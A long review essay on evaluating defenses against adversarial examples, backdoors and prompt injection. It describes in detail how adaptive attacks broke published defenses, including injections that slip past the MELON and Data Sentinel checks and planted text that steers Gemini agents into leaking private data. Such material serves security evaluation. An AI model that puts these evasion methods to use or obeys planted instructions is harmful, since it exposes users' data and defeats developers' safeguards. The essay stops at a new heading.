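Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied defenses that try to flag adversarial examples instead of labeling them correctly. They tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject against an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but lacks its weights. They measured success mainly by how much they had to change an image to fool both the classifier and the detector.

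Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers had suggested, even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. When they designed attacks for each detector, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

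One detector ran the classifier 30 times with different parts randomly switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. They then changed what the attack maximized, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The detector would have looked much stronger if they had stopped after their first attempt. On small color photographs, the successful attack needed changes about five times as large as an undefended model required, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they hadn't completely broken.

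A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven depended on hidden gradients, and adaptive attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their claims.

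Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, is much like the staircase. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had reportedly kept 80% accuracy under attack. An attack that replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Training against a weak attack had left the model vulnerable to a stronger one.

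Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put a number on this kind of false assurance. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as

obscurity = (true adversarial risk) − (risk measured with that attack),

where the true risk is the model's average loss under the worst permitted changes. Nobody can usually compute the true risk, but any better attack shows that the gap is at least a certain size. They used gradient-free search where the gradient was unusable and gradient attacks elsewhere.

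| Defense | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves images toward more typical ones | 75% | Under 10% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Under 1% |
| Guided denoiser, which cleans images with a neural network | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | No reduction found |

The denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose makers didn't know which defense they faced. Although the denoiser didn't hide its gradient, its white-box test had used images computed against the classifier alone. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier as one network, accuracy fell to zero. Adversarial training held up well against the gradient-free search, which succeeded on only 0.2% of images where the ordinary gradient attack had failed.

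### Defenses whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

The 2019 guidelines turned these failures into a checklist. They recommend, for example, checking that a many-step attack does better than a single-step one, and that doubling the steps doesn't raise the success rate. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to half its range, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because any image can be turned plain gray. Carlini and colleagues warn that following the checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. They add that Carlini and Wagner had included attackers unaware of the defense only to show that some detectors failed even against them. The two regretted not saying so explicitly, and discouraged others from citing their paper to justify such tests.

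In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defense papers that tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defenses from recent leading conferences and, without new techniques, reduced every one below its claimed performance. The researchers behind twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind the other did not reply to the first message.

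A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. ME-Net, for example, randomly deletes pixels and then reconstructs the image. The original evaluation approximated the gradient of this step but did not average over the random deletions. Averaging over 40 of them lowered an adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from 50% to 32%. The same network design reached over 40% with adversarial training alone, so ME-Net had made it less robust.

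Another defense, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to make the classifier's score jump abruptly so that gradients are useless to an attacker. The paper introducing it reported 50% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random nearby points and used this estimate to attack the classifier, which reduced its accuracy to 0.16%.

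The researchers at first expected one defense to survive their attacks. It gives each label its own detector, which can reject an image that the classifier has assigned to that label. Its creators had designed an attack to fool the classifier and then raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong labels. But only the detector for the chosen label has to be fooled, so the attack wasted much of its limited budget on the others. Targeting one label at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

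Not every defense's accuracy fell to zero. One defense mixes each input with other images before classifying it, and the paper that introduced it reported about 57% accuracy under its own adaptive attack. A better attack reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the same model scored without the mixing. The model was still fairly robust, but nearly all of that robustness came from its training rather than the mixing.

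### AutoAttack

Designing a separate attack for every defense takes skill and time. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built a standard test, AutoAttack, that anyone can run without tuning. It contains four attacks: two improved versions of the usual gradient attack, a third that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and a fourth that searches at random without gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

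Croce and Hein ran their fixed suite of attacks on 49 models whose defenses use no randomness. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, but the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation. A fixed suite can therefore expose many weak evaluations. However, Croce and Hein had to change the suite for models with randomized defenses, for instance by averaging 20 gradients at each step.

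They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, and other results also suggest that it isn't enough on its own. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 18.5%, while the tailored attack reduced it to 0.16%, though the two teams may have tested different copies of the model. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles an attack for each defense from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defenses, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. This is some evidence against the view of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated, although the parts came from attacks people had already devised.

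RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its standard scores. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard also lists each model's best known accuracy, which can come from another attack. When the two figures differ, the lower one is the better estimate of what an attacker could do.

### The Sabre dispute

Sabre, a defense by Diallo and Patras, cleans an image before passing it to a classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. Diallo and Patras claimed that attacks on small color photographs succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense. They also claimed that Sabre was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones.

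Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed to results that could not be right. In one test, the Sabre defense kept about 93% accuracy when the attacker could move every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any image gray. In another, the model was more accurate under attack than without one.

The cause was a line in the test code that replaced the usable gradient of Sabre's cleaning step with the approximation evaluators use when a gradient is missing. After Carlini removed the replacement, the defense's accuracy fell to 0% on the color photographs. On handwritten digits, it fell below 5%, and to 0% with more attack steps.

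Sabre's authors then changed the code three times, and Carlini reports breaking each version with a small edit:

- The second version rounded pixel values. Its substitute for the missing gradient pointed away from adversarial examples, and Carlini replaced it with a better approximation.
- The third rounded values in a different place, which made the gradient zero. Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%.
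- The fourth removed the rounding. The standard attack now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, which lowered accuracy to 4%.

The authors had earlier told Carlini that the rounding was a necessary part of the defense. Carlini says they would not check the examples from the last attack, so they have not confirmed that result.

In a reply that Carlini prints in full, the authors explain that by adaptive attacks they meant ones "that choose the most appropriate attack per sample given the defense". They had run AutoAttack and other existing attacks, and thought designing new ones for Sabre was outside the paper's scope. The passage where Athalye and colleagues define adaptive attacks partly supports this reading, since it recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. But they offer this as one useful approach, and their definition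 still requires an attacker who uses knowledge of the defense.

Carlini answers that the term has a standard meaning, that the Sabre paper never stated a different one, and that hundreds of defenses already withstand some fixed set of attacks. He is right, and the distinction matters to anyone deploying such a defense. If a defense survives the worst attack in a fixed set, that supports a claim only about attackers who use the attacks in that set. But readers of a security paper will reasonably take "robust against adaptive attacks" to cover people who read the paper and look for a way around the defense.

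Sabre's original evaluation was also wrong under the paper's own definition. For the first break, Carlini only corrected the test code and ran the attack from the original evaluation.

### How the choice of targets affects the record

The researchers behind these studies chose which defenses to attack, so their results don't show that every defense fails. Carlini and Wagner took the first detection papers to appear rather than picking ones that looked weak. But seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so they had to rebuild those themselves, possibly with differences from the originals.

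Athalye and colleagues provide the closest thing to a failure rate. They covered every accepted paper of a certain kind at one conference, leaving out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine defenses they tested failed, but nine is a small sample. If the nine were a random draw from similar papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share that fail would run from about 40% to 97%.

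Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses to illustrate different ideas, and when they expected several to fail in the same way, they included only one. They settled on the thirteen before knowing the results and reported all of them, so they didn't leave out any defense they failed to break. Still, breaking all thirteen doesn't show how often defenses in general would fail. Croce and Hein's sample was also limited, to models they could obtain or retrain. Sabre had visible signs of a faulty evaluation, which made it more likely to fail than most published defenses.

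Adding the counts together would also count some defenses twice, because four of the five that Uesato and colleagues tested were among Athalye and colleagues' nine. Carlini worked on most of these re-evaluations, but Croce and Hein reached similar conclusions without him, as did Uesato and colleagues.

Adversarial training is the main exception. The version that Athalye and colleagues could not break had a reported accuracy of about 47%, and AutoAttack lowered it only to 44%. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the defenses that withstand adaptive tests, but notes that it scales poorly to larger models. Defenses with proven guarantees also survive, though the guarantees typically cover only changes too small for people to see.

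These results are therefore good evidence that authors' own tests tend to overstate how well a new image defense works. They are weaker evidence that every defense fails, because other researchers have not re-evaluated most published defenses. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers that proposed new defenses, only one re-evaluated earlier ones.

### AI agents that attack defenses

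If AI agents could do this work, researchers could re-test far more defenses. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether they can. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and may alter each image within a fixed limit. The attack succeeds if it lowers the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

To find targets, they searched more than 600,000 papers and identified 211 varied defenses with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of work, often because it relied on outdated software, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. This sample is broader than those in the earlier re-evaluations, but it overrepresents defenses whose code still runs.

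In March 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defenses in their original research code (21%). It broke 13 of the 24 defenses that Google researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of those 24 (75%) but far fewer of the 51. The paper gives that score as 6 in one place and 9 in another.

Much of the difficulty came from the software. The 3.7 Sonnet agent got 31 of the 51 defenses running in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. A single step along the gradient produced working attacks on 13, and a full attack succeeded on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

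An agent's failure to break a defense on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the defense is sound. A success doesn't prove the defense is flawed either, because some of the implementations are simplified or may have poor settings. The scores also date from March 2025, and the much more capable models released since then would probably break more of these defenses.

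## Language-model defenses re-tested by stronger attackers

By 2020, nearly every paper proposing an image defense tested it with an adaptive attack. When researchers turned to language models, most went back to static attacks. They collected prompts that had worked on earlier models and counted how many still worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) attributes this to the lack of a good automated attack for text.

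On images, a simple program that follows the gradient finds adversarial examples with little computation and more reliably than a person could. Text is harder to search because an attacker has to replace whole tokens and can't change a word by a tiny amount. A small change in wording may also shift the model's behavior unpredictably. GCG, the best-known gradient method for text, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize about 20 tokens. It also needs careful tuning, and skilled people regularly do better by trial and error. Researchers therefore test defenses with known prompts, or with a general-purpose attack that they run with little computation and don't adapt to the defense.

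Known attack prompts are a poor test of a defense if its developers used similar prompts to build it. A filter may have learned only the typical phrasing of those prompts, and will then miss the same instruction in other words.

### Twelve defenses in four families

*The Attacker Moves Second* has 14 authors, among them researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They re-tested twelve defenses, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection:

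- Prompting defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a safety prompt optimized against known attacks.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate models that screen what goes into or comes out of the main model.
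- Secret-knowledge defenses (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The team chose whichever attack seemed most likely to defeat each defense. Every attack repeats a loop of proposing text, scoring how well it worked, and revising the best attempts. The gradient method calculates which tokens to swap. In reinforcement learning, a language model without safety training writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favor attacks that scored well. This model gets 32 sessions of five rounds on each test case and can read the methods section of the paper describing the defense. In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts and another model rates the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth method, people write the attacks in a contest.

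The attackers' access also varied. Only the gradient attack needed the model's weights, and the team used it only on RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities that the model assigned to certain text. The evolutionary search used the agent's responses and, against filters, the filter's score and verdict. In every case, the team assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and it checked every successful attack by hand.

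| Defense | Family | Success of a static or weak attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
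| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | 0% | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% |

The rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four filters are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent was tested in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email while reading text that an attacker may have planted. MetaSecAlign's 2% is the rate originally reported for it. The low rates for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel come from a description of the paper's chart in *New prompt injection papers* by the software developer Willison (2025). That description gives 0% for Model Armor, but the paper's detailed results give 28%.

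The static attack succeeded against the undefended Gemini agent in 30% of scenarios, and the search succeeded in all of them. With Spotlighting, the rates were 28% and 99%, so the defense barely lowered the success rate of either attack.

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a paper that used it to test any defense on this model would have reported a perfect result. The search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini without a defense. Spotlighting lowered this to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, while PromptGuard left it at 75%.

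Some of the broken defenses therefore did help. PIGuard helped on both models, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. Prompt Sandwiching hardly affected ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks.

The last two columns of the table also differ in how many tries the attacker gets. The static attack uses one fixed template, while the search counts as successful if any of up to 800 queries works. The rise from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign therefore reflects both adaptation and persistence. The 96% figure is still more relevant to a developer worried about persistent attackers.

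### Defenses that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, and the system rejects the text. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the defense caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones.

To succeed in the re-test, the attacker had to get past the detector and make the main model do a different task, such as sorting spam when the user had asked whether a text was positive or negative. The reinforcement-learning attacker failed at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them. It eventually got past the detector in every case, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

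MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarize the material the agent has read. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the material presumably prompted it, so MELON blocks the action. The search found injections that took effect only in the first run. The search usually succeeded even without information about how MELON works, so keeping the design secret gave only limited protection.

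### People and automated search

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's goal, and participants wrote text for the agent to come across during the task. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. Shorter successful texts earned more points. Participants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

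Most individual submissions failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. The published rate for a few combinations is 0.0%, so if people did beat every challenge, they needed more than 2,000 submissions per success on those combinations. The rates are noisy because they depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted. For example, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), though the filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers.

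The team compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them. People collectively succeeded in all 29, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Three people tried every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, a lead of fewer than two scenarios over the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

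The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people are better attackers than programs. The automated search also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models might search better. The comparison is much stronger evidence that an agent can be vulnerable even when an automated search has failed, and *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends that developers use both human attackers and automated search.

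### Unlimited computing and likely harm

A search with plentiful computing can show that a defense is breakable, but it doesn't show that anyone will take the trouble to break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* responds that security researchers normally assume a capable attacker, because a test should measure the defense's strength and not the attacker's lack of resources. A heavy computing requirement counts as real protection only when it exceeds what current technology can deliver, as in cryptography. A defense that a cluster of processors can overcome in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

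This is a good reason not to call such a defense robust, but it doesn't show how likely harm is. The paper's query counts are more persuasive. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which an attacker can make without unlimited computing power.

The assumption about feedback is more generous to the attacker. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger doesn't see the agent's responses or a filter's score, and can't make the stranger repeat the same request dozens of times. But the attacker could get much of this feedback by practicing on their own account with the same product.

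In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses on five models against a more limited attacker. This attacker doesn't know which defense is in place or what the user has asked for, and learns only how many times an injection succeeded. The same injection also has to work across several user requests. A language model revises the injections using a small number of queries.

PIGuard stopped every static attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time, far below the 71% in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The models, tasks and ways of counting all differed, so feedback may explain only part of the gap. Still, a company that relied on PIGuard's static result would have underestimated even this more restricted attacker.

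Ma and colleagues describe the earlier study as a white-box test that is hard to reproduce because people helped generate the attacks. The white-box label is mostly wrong, since only the attack on RPO used gradients. The criticism about reproducibility is fair for the contest, and the reinforcement-learning attacks are also hard to reproduce because they used a model that isn't public.

### Other re-tests of agents and models

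Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open models several months before *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave the attacker the weights of both the agent and the defense. Ordinary injections succeeded against the undefended agents in 56% of cases with Vicuna-7B and 9% with Llama3-8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time in every test, even though the agents now had defenses.

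One defense, a detector trained to recognize prompt injections, caught 61% of ordinary injections but only 1% of adaptive ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. These results apply most directly to companies that build agents on published models and use published detectors. The test was small, with 100 cases, and the attacker could prepare a separate text for each.

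He, Wang and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). For each defense, they took the most successful static attack and the most successful of six adaptive ones. The average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

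Some of that increase may not be due to adaptation. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40 that they had selected as vulnerable, because running them on every case would have cost too much. Even so, attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low success rates when static and rates of up to 50% when adaptive, which fits the other re-tests.

Google DeepMind's account of its own testing, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that small changes to an attack defeated many defenses that had done well in static tests. Seven of its 14 authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

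The threat model in the Gemini report is fairly realistic. The attacker plants text in something Gemini will read, such as an email, to make it send out the user's private information. The attacker doesn't know what that information is, so the attack program uses invented conversations to search for one text that works across many of them. In some tests the program has access only to Gemini's output, and in others it also has access to probabilities. Shi and colleagues tested the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products, so the results may overstate the risk to users of those products. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

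Whether training helps may depend on how it is done. Defenders can train a model on a fixed set of examples or on new attacks generated against that model, and image researchers had found that only the second approach gave real robustness. This difference could explain why *The Attacker Moves Second* found that MetaSecAlign's training gave essentially no protection, while Shi and colleagues report that training Gemini on attacks made it harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. Shi and colleagues still don't consider training sufficient. Google used its findings to improve Gemini 2.5, yet the evolutionary search later succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defenses.

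He and colleagues propose their own training method, RETA, which rewards a simulated attacker for trying varied approaches and teaches the agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. The six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other. With 40 cases per attack, this would be 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. These are good results for a defense under adaptive attack, but they come from the team that designed it, and earlier defenses also looked good in their original tests.

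### Rules enforced outside the model

*The Attacker Moves Second* did not test "plan-then-execute" defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides what steps to take before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't add a step. The team skipped these systems because it expected its attacks to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. It noted that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. The paper's finding that none of the twelve defenses it tested was robust therefore doesn't cover them.

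CaMeL belongs to a wider class of defenses that control what an agent can do, whatever text it has read. Ordinary software checks each action the agent tries to take and allows it only if fixed rules permit it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with how programmers dealt with attacks on databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and databases would run them. Programmers solved the problem by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, not by getting better at detecting malicious commands.

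If the rules forbid payments to unknown accounts, no wording can make the software allow one. But this guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, and an attacker may still do harm through actions they permit.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every request an agent makes to use a tool. The check is fixed code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works. The researchers therefore aimed an adaptive attack at that model, presenting the malicious action as a harmless, approved step. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

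| Application | No defense, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The best adaptive attack must do at least as well as the static one, so the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% shows that this adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker who used the better of the two attacks for each application would average 4.8%.

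The test also used only eight user tasks per application and one hand-written adaptive attack. Workspace provides no evidence about Progent, since the undefended agent ignored every injection there. The three runs gave very similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the same model, so they don't show how Progent would do on other tasks or with other models. Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this kind. They acknowledge these limits and call the result preliminary.

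Other tests make the result more credible. Progent's developers had reported that their own adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5 to 4.2% of the time. Ma and colleagues used a different adaptive attack and GPT-4o-mini. Of the five defenses they singled out for having kept the success rate of static attacks near zero, only Progent withstood the adaptive attack.

In the LaunchSafe test, Progent reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 45% to 27%, or to 26% under the adaptive attack. Each task also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. CaMeL reduced task completion less, according to Narisetty and colleagues, who cite its developers' report that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, while using nearly three times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, though the developers demonstrated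 indirect ways for information to leak.

These systems cannot prevent some harms. Planted text may lead an agent to write a misleading summary without taking any forbidden action. The user may also request something that requires acting on untrusted text, such as adding any meeting mentioned in an email to a calendar. Systems like CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who get many requests may start approving them without looking. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever the text says. Strict rules for requests like these are also hard to write.

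### A filter in application code

Another defense outside the model checks a chatbot's replies before they are sent. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a database access code, into a chatbot's hidden instructions. An attacking program tried to extract them by sending ten messages per round and revising the most successful ones. The chatbot and the attacking program both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

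Five defenses failed within 300 rounds. A screen on incoming messages broke first, in round 39, and instructions telling the model never to reveal secrets broke in round 49. The defense that lasted longest placed security rules both before and after the rest of the prompt, and it held until round 277. It leaked only harmless fragments in its first 25 rounds, so a test that stopped there would have made it look safe.

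The defense that held was a filter, a few lines of ordinary code that block any response containing a piece of the hidden instructions. It leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. A combination of all the defenses, including this filter, also leaked nothing in three runs. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks across all six runs, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.

The result doesn't show that the secrets were safe, because the scoring program looked for almost the same thing as the filter. It counted a leak only when a response contained a secret, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words from the hidden instructions, and the filter had already blocked responses like these. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would miss a secret that the chatbot had reworded or encoded. A determined attacker would presumably ask for the secrets in one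 of those forms. The test does show that the filter reliably blocks exact copies of a secret, whatever message the attacker sends.

The study also gives no figure for how many harmless responses the filter blocked, so its effect on usefulness is unknown. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company. Their simplest advice, which doesn't depend on the test, is that developers should keep secrets out of the model's instructions, because a model can't reveal information it doesn't have.

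Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, applies similar reasoning to agents. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can see private files shouldn't be able to send messages unless a person approves them. Willison welcomed the rule but pointed out that an agent without private data could still do damage if it reads untrusted text and can change things. Meta then relabeled the permitted combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

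## How often adaptive tests are missing, and why

The re-tests of language-model defenses covered a few dozen systems that the attackers chose themselves, so they show what can happen under an adaptive test but not how many papers lack one. Only research on backdoors has a good count of such papers.

### The count for backdoor defenses

In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) analyzed 183 papers on backdoor defenses. All but two appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. The other two describe older defenses that later papers often use for comparison. For each paper, the team recorded the datasets, attacks and poisoning rates, whether the researchers had tested against an adaptive attacker, and what the attacker knew about the defense.

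About 105 of the 181 defense papers (58%) consider an adaptive attacker, and about 76 don't. The share is roughly 55% for the 133 papers from AI conferences and 67% for the 48 from security conferences. With so few security papers, the difference could be due to chance.

In the introduction to the same review, Abad and colleagues write that researchers "almost never" test defenses against adaptive attackers who are aware of the defense mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with the 58%. Most plausibly, the 58% includes any test that a paper presents as adaptive, even a brief one whose attacker makes little use of the defense's details, while "almost never" reflects a stricter standard. But they don't explain the difference or report how many adaptive tests were thorough, so "almost never" may be an exaggeration. The 58% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of defenses with an adequate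 adaptive test.

Their other counts suggest that the rest of the testing is often easy on the defense too:

- More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. About 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. (The review's conclusion has 73% using *only* the two small collections, a much stronger claim.)
- The most common attacks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017. None of the five most common is newer than 2021.
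- The usual poisoning rates are 1% and 5% of the training data. About 5% of papers tried 0.5%, and 10% tried 20%.
- Only nine of the 183 papers report how well the attack was hidden. A trigger can be invisible in an image and still leave obvious traces inside the model, so a defense may catch one kind of hidden attack and miss another.

Abad and colleagues also re-ran 15 or 16 published defenses (the paper gives both numbers) in more than 3,000 experiments, with five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. On MNIST, NAD and PDB held the attack success rate to about 10 to 18% while the models still labeled at least 92% of clean images correctly. On ImageNet-1K, PDB failed completely, and NAD cut the models' accuracy to about 0.1%. Only Meta-Sift worked at that scale, with attack success near zero and an accuracy of about 71%. Across ten repeats of a single experiment, attack success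 rates varied widely for more than half of the defenses.

These re-runs don't show what an adaptive attacker would add. The introduction describes them as including adaptive attacks, but the team used five published attacks without adjusting them to the defense under test. The team also ran every defense with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they are. The experiments do show that a defense's success on tiny images is a poor guide to its success on large ones, even against old attacks.

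### No count for jailbreaks and prompt injections

Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for jailbreak or prompt-injection defenses. The closest source is *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 78 papers collected up to October 2025, 37 of which present attacks. Fourteen of those attacks search for effective text automatically, but researchers still test defenses mainly with hand-written templates. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the defense papers do this.

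In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 language-model security papers from leading conferences for nine pitfalls, such as test data leaking into training. Two reviewers read each paper, and every paper had at least one pitfall. The nine don't include the lack of an adaptive attacker, so the study doesn't show how often adaptive tests are missing.

Some other researchers give only general impressions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that most evaluations use a fixed attack strategy. Ma and colleagues think most prompt-injection defenses are tested only on the fixed strings that come with a benchmark, and Shi and colleagues say something similar about academic work. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) report that the papers on three detectors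 largely ignored adaptive attacks, and that several defenses that retrain the model were tested mainly on one injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase.

Adaptive tests are probably missing in most cases, since many independent teams agree on this. But several of those teams are also offering a new benchmark or attack to fill the gap, which gives them a reason to emphasize it.

### Adaptive tests that are too weak

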